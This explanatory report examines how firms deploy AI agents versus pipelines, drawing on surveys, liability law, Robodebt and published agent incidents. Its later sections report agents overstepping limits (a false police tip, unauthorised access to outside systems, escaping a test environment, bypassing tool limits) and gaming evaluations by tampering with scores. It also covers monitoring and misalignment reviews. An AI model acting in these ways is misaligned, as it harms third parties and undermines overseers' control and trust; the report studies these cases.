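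To look for economic effects in hiring, Borri and colleagues estimated the exposure of 1,784 US companies to AI agents by how closely their share prices moved with weekly growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher went on to have 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, the decline was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no clear relationship with hiring once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents.

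This is some evidence that investors see agents as different from other AI, and that the difference matters for jobs. It is weaker evidence about who uses agents. Each estimate relies on about 26 weeks of share prices, and a company's shares may rise with agent use because it runs agents itself, sells to firms that do, or makes the chips that agents run on. A company that used agents for half its work could also appear unexposed if investors hadn't noticed. Borri and colleagues did find that more exposed companies were more likely to mention AI agents in later filings, but only by 1.39 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

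## Surveys and case studies of firms

Usage records seldom show who chose an AI system's steps or why a firm didn't give the system more freedom. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues put these questions to people who build such systems, interviewing 20 teams and collecting 306 responses to an online survey. Other surveys cover far more firms, but few define an agent, and most official ones don't ask about agents.

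### Twenty systems in use

All 20 systems had real users, with 14 in full production and six in pilots. Sixteen follow preset steps, and only one explores freely. That one moves a company's code to newer versions of Spark, a program for processing large datasets. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's system. It is still a bounded agent, because people chose its task and its changes reach the live code only after they pass automatic tests.

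The survey supports the same conclusion. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran fewer than 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. These figures come from 60 answers rather than 306 because the researchers excluded systems that had not been deployed and every question was optional. Even with a random sample of that size, each percentage could be off by about 12 points in either direction. The step counts also don't distinguish a pipeline with nine preset steps from an agent that chooses nine steps itself.

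In the system that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, a second model scores how confident it is in each response. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The team that built the system has no quick way to test its work, because there are no public data on such cases and experts need months to collect and label examples. Some mistakes become apparent only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is late. Reviewers therefore can't be sure of catching every failure, although the chain model assumes they do.

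### Why the builders held back

Reliability was the most common worry. Of the 29 people who ranked their challenges, 11 put technical performance first, which includes reliability, while five chose compliance and user trust and one chose governance. Teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the models' plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. The lower running cost of preset steps seems to have mattered less, since teams considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the systems saved.

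Many teams limited what the agent could change as well as how long it could run. Six teams gave it read-only access. One such agent investigates failures in a company's computer systems, writes a bug report and proposes a fix, which an engineer then carries out. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

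Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through contacts at large technology companies, then widened the search through conferences and other professional events. They advertised the survey at an agent summit, at a meetup, in an online course and on social media. Fifteen of the 20 teams came from mature organisations. The researchers warn against treating the results as estimates of how common each design is.

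The study's recruitment probably makes pipelines look rarer than they are. A firm that reads invoices with a language model but doesn't call the system an agent would have had little reason to respond. But firms with unusually autonomous systems may have kept them secret. The study's funders include Accenture, Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell AI services, though a finding that most agents follow preset steps is unlikely to help them sell autonomous agents.

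The data are also old for this field. The interviews ran from April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If METR's time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since the last interview, they have grown more than tenfold. Firms that limited their agents to five steps because the models were unreliable may have since raised the limit.

Pan and colleagues expect human checks to remain because teams choose to design systems that way. They note that prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones, and conclude that teams reduce autonomy when they put a system into use. But the prototypes could also be early versions of more autonomous products that firms deployed later. Following up with the same teams would help settle this. If their prototypes reached customers and still ran for as many steps, the limits on autonomy seen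 in 2025 were temporary.

### What official surveys count

The US government's main survey of business AI use has no question that separates agents from other AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions", and lists "virtual agents" as an example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition. A firm that uses an agent and a firm that uses a speech-to-text program would therefore both answer "yes".

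A supplement to the survey comes closer to measuring delegation by recording whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented an employee's task or introduced a new one. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 66% of those used it only to augment tasks. That leaves about 6% of all firms (34% of 18%) that could have used AI to take over employees' tasks, whether through an agent or a pipeline.

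*AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked whether each firm was using, including in a pilot, or planning to use each technology on a list. Of the 16% of firms that used AI, 7% used "agentic AI", or about 1.1% of all firms.

Even this figure may not measure agents. The survey's glossary gives autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation as examples of agentic AI. Robotic process automation is software that repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes, so it isn't an agent. Few of the people in follow-up interviews knew the term "agentic AI". Among firms that used AI or planned to, use of agentic AI was highest, at 12%, in the group that combines farming, mining, manufacturing and energy, so some respondents may have been thinking of machinery.

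The 7% figure is for early 2025. A newer edition, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), came out on 29 October. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of firms using any AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. If 7% of those firms still used agentic AI, they would make up about 2.2% of all firms, but the agentic share has probably risen.

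Other statistics offices use categories that overlap with agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) groups "virtual agents or chat bots" together, and 28.2% of AI-using firms had one or the other. In 2021, the closest category in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* was AI that automates workflows or helps with decisions, and its example was again robotic process automation. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, 7.7% of firms used AI of any kind that year, and 20.0% did in 2025. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, reports on language models, image tools and robotics but not agents, and is exploring how to measure "agentic workflows".

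| Survey | Firms using AI | Category closest to agents | Share of all firms in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | None | Unknown |
| ONS, June 2026 (10 or more employees) | 35% | None | Unknown |
| Statistics Canada, April to May 2026 | 19.2% | Virtual agents or chatbots | 5.4% |
| DSIT, February to May 2025 (5 or more employees) | 16% | Agentic AI, including scripted automation | 1.1% |
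| Eurostat, 2021 | 7.7% | Automating workflows or assisting decisions | 3% |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* proposes that the Census Bureau ask firms a better question, namely how much of their spending on conversational and generative AI supports the use of agents. The answers would distinguish a firm with one trial agent from a firm that relies on hundreds, although each firm would still need a definition of an agent to respond.

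### A 19-point fall in one month

In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether their firms let AI agents change live software after automatic tests alone, with no human review. Among firms with agents, 56% allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

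Random variation probably doesn't explain the whole fall. August's survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with agents. If July's survey had a similar number, allowing for sampling error would put the true fall between 7 and 31 points.

But neither sample was random, since people chose to take part, and different people answered each month. Plumb notes that final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. This difference can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in both months, so having more of them should have raised August's figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

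Over the same month, the share of respondents using OpenAI's own tools for testing AI rose from 31% to 59%. Firms don't usually adopt software that fast, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of firms. If so, the different mix of firms may also explain part of the fall in trust. A third survey with the same questions would be more informative than any further analysis of these two.

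In the August survey, 32% of firms with agents allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing them. Firms had good reason to be careful. Among those that tested their AI before release, 61% had in the previous year seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

An October survey by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found a similar mixture of enthusiasm and caution. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reports that 90% of the IT managers and technology leaders surveyed wanted agents to power autonomous IT operations within two years. Yet 77% said their organisation didn't want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. If everyone answered both questions, at least 67% gave both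 answers. The "autonomous" operations these respondents want would therefore still include human checks.

The 77% and VentureBeat's 42% come from different questions, so the gap between them may not mean that one group of firms is much more cautious. A firm could let an agent correct a spelling mistake on its website after automatic tests and still not want AI to decide when to shut down a server. Neither survey shows how many firms would let an agent choose its own goals.

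### How the same firms can yield 1% or 55%

Survey estimates of the share of firms that use AI at all vary widely. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, almost four times the Census Bureau's 18%. ONS explains that executives tend to report any use anywhere in the firm, while other surveys capture use by particular workers or departments. Larger firms also use AI more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%.

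Surveys about agents are also hard to interpret because sellers use the term loosely. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did so. A manager can therefore honestly report that the firm has bought an agent when the product is a chatbot that the supplier renamed.

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 firms, and 200 of them use AI. Of those 200, 10 have agents that choose their own steps, and another 40 have chatbots or scripts that their suppliers call agents. Of the other 150 AI users, 60 plan to adopt agents within two years.

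| What the survey counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Agents that choose their own steps, among all firms | 1% |
| Agents that choose their own steps, among AI users | 5% |
| Anything a supplier calls an agent, among AI users | 25% |
| Anything a supplier calls an agent, or a plan to adopt one, among AI users | 55% |

Survey estimates of agent use can depend heavily on whether they count firms that only plan to use agents. In the UK government's data, 5% of firms that used AI or planned to were using agentic AI, and another 13% planned to, so counting plans raises the figure from 5% to 18%.

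Survey results also depend on whom the sponsor chooses to ask. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports on a survey by Georgian, an investment firm, and NewtonX, a research company. In it, 44% of executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies said their firms had adopted agentic AI. That is more than twice the share of all Canadian businesses that used any AI in Statistics Canada's survey. Both figures could be accurate, because software companies adopt AI early, but the 44% can't be used to estimate how many restaurants or builders use agents.

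The share of firms that use AI also differs from the share of work done with it. ONS found that only 10% of AI-using firms with 10 or more employees used AI extensively. Low adoption among firms is therefore compatible with the steep growth in agents' token use.

### Plans and forecasts

Gartner forecast in June 2025 that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also forecast that firms would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Gartner sells advice on buying technology, and its forecasts shouldn't count as evidence of what firms have done. The first forecast will also be hard to check, since no official survey counts work decisions. Even an accurate count wouldn't measure how important the decisions were. An insurer's software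 might approve 10,000 small claims while its managers make one far more important decision, to leave the home insurance market.

Firms' own short-term plans have a better record. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of US firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about the same share were using it by the end of June. But those plans covered any use of AI, which can require only a subscription. Handing decisions to an agent may take longer because the firm has to connect it to other systems, test it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Only four in ten organisations in the Riverbed survey said their IT systems were ready for agentic AI.

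### Law, liability and insurance

Most firms don't name the law as their main obstacle to using AI. In the UK government's survey, 71% had found no use for AI and 60% lacked skills, while 28% mentioned unclear regulation. However, 72% of the firms that mentioned regulation called it a significant barrier, rising to 81% in finance and real estate. In Canada, 13.4% of businesses named cybersecurity or privacy, more than named cost. These answers are about AI in general, and agents that can open files and send messages probably raise greater privacy concerns than chatbots do.

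Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where it is used. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The requirement would probably not cover an agent that settles claims for spoiled food.

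Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A bank could let an agent assess loan applications while trained staff monitor its decisions and can reverse them. The oversight duty also applies to high-risk pipelines, but a system's limits are easier to explain when people wrote its steps. An open-ended agent would make compliance harder, because staff can't easily judge whether to override a plan whose purpose the agent chose.

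The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Firms planning during that debate had to design for the duty without knowing when it would start.

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The rule applies to a pipeline that rejects loan applications without human involvement, just as it would to an agent.

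Firms worry about liability even where no such rule applies. One architecture practice in the UK government's study asked who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. A firm can't expect to pass the blame to the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

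A firm can limit its possible losses by limiting what an agent may do. If an agent handles 300 claims a month and may pay no more than A$500 per claim, wrong payments can cost the firm at most A$150,000 a month. There is no such ceiling on losses from an agent that can renegotiate contracts with repair firms. Liability therefore gives firms a reason to prefer bounded agents to open-ended ones, even if both are equally accurate.

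Insurance could cover part of the risk, but some policies now exclude it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The exclusion applies regardless of how autonomously the AI acts, so a firm that replaced an agent with a pipeline using the same model might still have no cover.

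Losing insurance cover affects small firms most. Suppose removing a human check saves $50,000 a year but adds a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $5 million claim. The added claims would cost an average of $5,000 a year, so a large company would save money by removing the check. Without insurance, one claim could bankrupt a firm with $1 million in reserves, so it has good reason to keep the check.

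## Evidence on where harm arises

If harm from AI grows with the volume of work, most of it will come from whichever kind of system does the most work. But if the worst harm comes from rare disasters, a few highly autonomous systems could account for most of the risk while doing very little of the work. The harm recorded so far fits the first pattern better. The case for the second rests mostly on what agents may soon be able to do.

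### What makes a mistake costly

An error rate is a poor measure of harm because harm also depends on how many errors occur before anyone notices, how much damage each one does, and what share nobody puts right. The table shows four invented faults at an insurer. Lasting damage is the product of these three quantities.

| Fault | Errors before anyone notices | Damage per error | Share never put right | Lasting damage |
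|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pipeline misreads some invoices | 100 | A$50 | 10% | A$500 |
| The same pipeline applies a wrong rule for six months | 12,000 | A$50 | 10% | A$60,000 |
| A bounded agent pays claims it should refuse | 3 | A$500 | 50% | A$750 |
| An open-ended agent signs a bad contract with repair firms | 1 | A$400,000 | 100% | A$400,000 |

The open-ended agent makes the fewest mistakes but does the most damage. The wrong rule does 120 times as much damage as the misread invoices, although the same pipeline causes both. Finding the wrong rule after one month instead of six would reduce the damage to A$10,000.

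### A million actions, mostly minor

The largest set of ratings comes from the API half of Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, in which Claude judged a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each in context. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

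That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. If people supervised irreversible calls as often as other calls, about 2,160 of the 8,000 (27%) would have had no visible human involvement.

There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Firms may require approval mainly before irreversible steps, which would reduce the number of irreversible calls with no visible human. But irreversible steps may be more common in complex work, where people are less involved. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If the 67% rate applied to the irreversible calls, about 2,640 of them would have had no visible human. The published percentages are consistent with any number from zero to 8,000.

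The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic checked some by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the records. If a fifth of the calls in that 73% had no human involved, the estimate of unsupervised irreversible calls would rise from 2,160 to about 3,320. Customers may also review calls later, where Anthropic can't see it.

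Small percentages are especially sensitive to rating errors. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls it labelled irreversible would actually be reversible. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests, so some of the trades and data thefts in the sample may have been tests.

Anthropic grouped similar calls and gave each group an average score from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk score reflects how bad the consequences could be if something went wrong, not how often things go wrong.

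| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In these examples, the more autonomous actions are less risky. An agent can check a server all night without doing harm, while a system that follows orders exactly can show a patient's records to the wrong person. But Anthropic chose the examples for their extreme scores, so they don't establish a general rule. Few groups scored high on both measures. The riskiest of these, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, and Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

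The scores have no fixed criteria, and Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions. It also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers. This protects customers' privacy, but a dangerous use by a single customer wouldn't appear. Such a study can show that most actions are minor, but it can't rule out a few very dangerous ones.

The sample also reflects where people used agents early on. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of the code. Suppose 0.2% of software calls and 1.4% of all others are irreversible. If software makes up half of the calls, the overall rate is 0.8%. If software fell to a quarter of the calls, the overall rate would rise to 1.1%, even with both underlying rates unchanged.

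Growth in volume probably matters more. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew 66-fold between December 2025 and September 2026. If tool calls grew even a tenth as much and the irreversible share stayed at 0.8%, there would be several times as many irreversible actions.

### One wrong rule and 433,000 people

Pipelines can do great harm by repeating the same error. Australia's Robodebt scheme, used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments, ran on fixed rules and ordinary software, with no language model. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights they were supposed to have worked, and compared the result with the income they had reported. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence such as payslips, the welfare agency could treat the difference as a debt.

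The flaw was that benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The benefit, using rates invented to keep the sums simple, is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income while claiming, the person is entitled to the full A$500.

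If the tax records show one employer for the whole year, averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. The software then reduces the benefit by half of A$900, or A$450, leaving A$50. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, it calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

In its 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,070, and the average payment was about A$1,970.

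Government refunds couldn't undo all the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. Complaints became widespread at the end of 2016, and a tribunal ruled against the method in March 2017, but the government kept using it until November 2019. Detecting an error therefore limits the damage only if someone who can stop the system is willing to do so.

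Rating each action separately would probably not have revealed the danger. Each debt notice was a letter the agency could later withdraw, and the software had almost no autonomy. The harm came from the number of notices and from the agency's decision to make people disprove debts it hadn't proved.

One advantage of a repeated error is that correcting it once can help everyone affected. After the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and refund them together. If an agent had investigated each person differently, someone might have had to review 433,000 lines of reasoning. But agents can also repeat errors. If a thousand firms run agents on the same model, a weakness in that model may affect all of them, and no single firm would have enough cases to see the pattern.

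### What agents did outside their tests

No agent incident described here harmed nearly as many people as Robodebt. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data its owner had restricted, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency.

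The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

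The tip had little effect because it was labelled as spam, which Anthropic didn't control. Had an officer followed it up, it would have wasted police time and perhaps given a family false hope. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the agent's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

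The case is also evidence that less powerful agents can cause trouble, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. But the agent did choose its own tasks, which is one feature of an open-ended agent, and this made its actions harder to anticipate.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to reach an outside system. An earlier search covered security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The second rate is more useful for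 estimating how often an agent gains unauthorised access when it has the opportunity.

Neither rate would predict the next incident well, because all four incidents had a common cause. The same outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. The model's persistence helped it solve hard, open-ended problems but also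 gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

This is some of the most direct evidence on open-ended agents, and it suggests that they are hard to test in advance. Tests can cover the steps people wrote for a pipeline, but only some of the plans an agent might make over days of work.

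Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused the training of its most advanced models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Someone must first know there is a reason to give that order, however, and Anthropic took weeks to report the police tip and about seven months to find the January incident.

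### How often agents cheat

Incidents show that something can happen, but usually not how often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the score instead of doing the work. This test is one of 17 benchmarks in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios.

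| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to the hypothetical firm whose agent does 300 jobs a month, the agent would cheat on two or three of them with the best model and about 188 with the worst. A firm's choice of model could affect the amount of cheating more than doubling or halving its use of agents. Real rates may be lower, because ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat than tests designed to reveal it.

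The average can also hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A firm whose work resembled that one scenario would have a much bigger problem than the average suggests.

The damage from cheating also varies widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The team might lose an hour if the file was backed up, or weeks of work if it wasn't, and the missing report would delay the team's discovery of the loss.

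Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view stated in that headline. This view has some experimental support. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misbehaviour. But greater capability doesn't have to mean more cheating. In Gray Swan's results, two of the strongest models of late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least.

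*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Even a rate as low as one cheating run in 125 may be too high for an agent with access to the computers that train new models, though it may be acceptable for one that drafts sales emails.

### Low risk because the models can't do more

Anthropic claimed that its models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged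 the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Reassurances based on what models can't do soon go out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have grown about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December. The risk didn't necessarily grow by as much, because time horizons don't measure the ability to deceive people or evade monitoring. But such reassurances need checking again with each new model, whereas an argument based on strong safeguards could still hold as models become more capable.

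Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

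METR has found little sign so far of agents permanently escaping control. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its list, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived people, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. In none did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all "if applied", which depends on someone reading the logs. METR also thinks that agents were far from able to keep themselves running against a determined effort to shut them down.

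### Does a small share mean a small risk?

One view is that the total risk will stay small if firms give little work to open-ended agents. Fewer hours of unsupervised work mean fewer opportunities for a bad plan, so if the risk per hour stays constant, halving the hours halves the expected number of accidents. Firms that keep agents within narrow limits also cap their losses.

The weak point is the risk per hour. Suppose open-ended agents do a share *s* of all AI work and each hour of their work carries *r* times as much expected harm as an hour of other AI work. Their share of total harm is then

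*s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*).

| Harm per hour, compared with other AI work | Open-ended agents do 2% of the work | Open-ended agents do 9% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% of harm | 9% of harm |
| 10 times | 17% | 50% |
| 50 times | 51% | 83% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 99% |

The 9% column is close to the middle of the estimate from task data. If open-ended agents are 50 times as dangerous per hour as other AI work, they produce about half the harm even when they do only 2% of the work. Nobody has measured this multiple, and it probably varies greatly between an agent that can only read and write reports and one that can move money or change software.

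The opposing view is that the average multiple hardly matters, because a catastrophe would require abilities and access that only a few systems have. Those systems are mostly inside AI companies, where staff work with models before public release and some tests run without the safeguards in released products. Agents in these companies may have access to the code, computers and experiments used to build the next model. At OpenAI, staff already get nearly all their AI-written text from an agent product.

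Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports part of this view. It concludes that catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage" both for misalignment Anthropic already knows about and for unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The comparison doesn't cover criminals who use a model to attack others. That danger depends much more on who can use the released models, and a criminal may need only a bounded agent with a clear task.

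Evidence from incidents also seems to suggest that harm arises inside AI companies, but this is partly because those companies look for incidents and publish what they find. An insurer whose agent sent a false report to the police might never know. Few ordinary firms could search millions of transcripts, and those that found something might not disclose it. The number of known incidents therefore can't show whether agents misbehave more often inside AI companies than outside them.

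The stronger argument for concentration is based on severity. A wrong claim payment harms one customer, but a misaligned agent that secretly affected the training of a new model could influence everything that model did for millions of users. No such case is known, so the argument depends on what agents in that position could do, and the METR review is more relevant than the count of past incidents.

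The first view is a good guide to everyday harm. Most wrong refusals, lost files and mistaken payments will probably come from the systems that handle the most cases, and many of those will be pipelines. But the view is misleading when people use the share of commercial work to judge the chance of a catastrophe. An AI company could run one dangerous agent for a week, and the agent's work would barely change any count of paid AI use.

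### Where to put the inspectors

If harm rises with the number of automated decisions, oversight should start with the organisations that make the most automated decisions about people, whether or not they use agents. A regulator could require them to test new rules on past cases, review a random sample of decisions, and track complaints and successful appeals. It would also need the power to stop a system. Many people complained about Robodebt but had no power to halt it. The EU's rules on automated decisions already apply to pipelines as well as agents. This seems right, because being wrongly chased for a debt harms a person just as much whether a fixed rule or an agent made the error.

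If catastrophic risk depends on a few systems, inspectors should work inside a small number of AI companies and examine models before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial of this approach, assessing the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI has also accepted part of this case in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

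Outside inspection is still weak because the companies control what inspectors can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check either judgement. A government inspector with a legal right to see the evidence and a duty to protect trade secrets could at least check the evidence for the public.

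Thousands of firms between these two groups use bounded agents. Requiring a person to approve every action would be expensive, and Anthropic argues that it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a firm could save money by requiring approval only for those. At 30 seconds per approval, checking 1,000 actions takes more than eight hours, while checking the eight irreversible ones takes four minutes.

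The eight are difficult to identify in advance. The instructions in the Philadelphia case listed prohibited actions, and an agent that chose its own tasks found one the list had left out. A firm can instead list what the agent may do and send everything else to a person. This works for an agent that settles claims, because its permitted actions fit on a page. It works much less well for an open-ended agent, because the firm would have to keep adding permissions for plans it hadn't foreseen, and someone would have to judge each plan.
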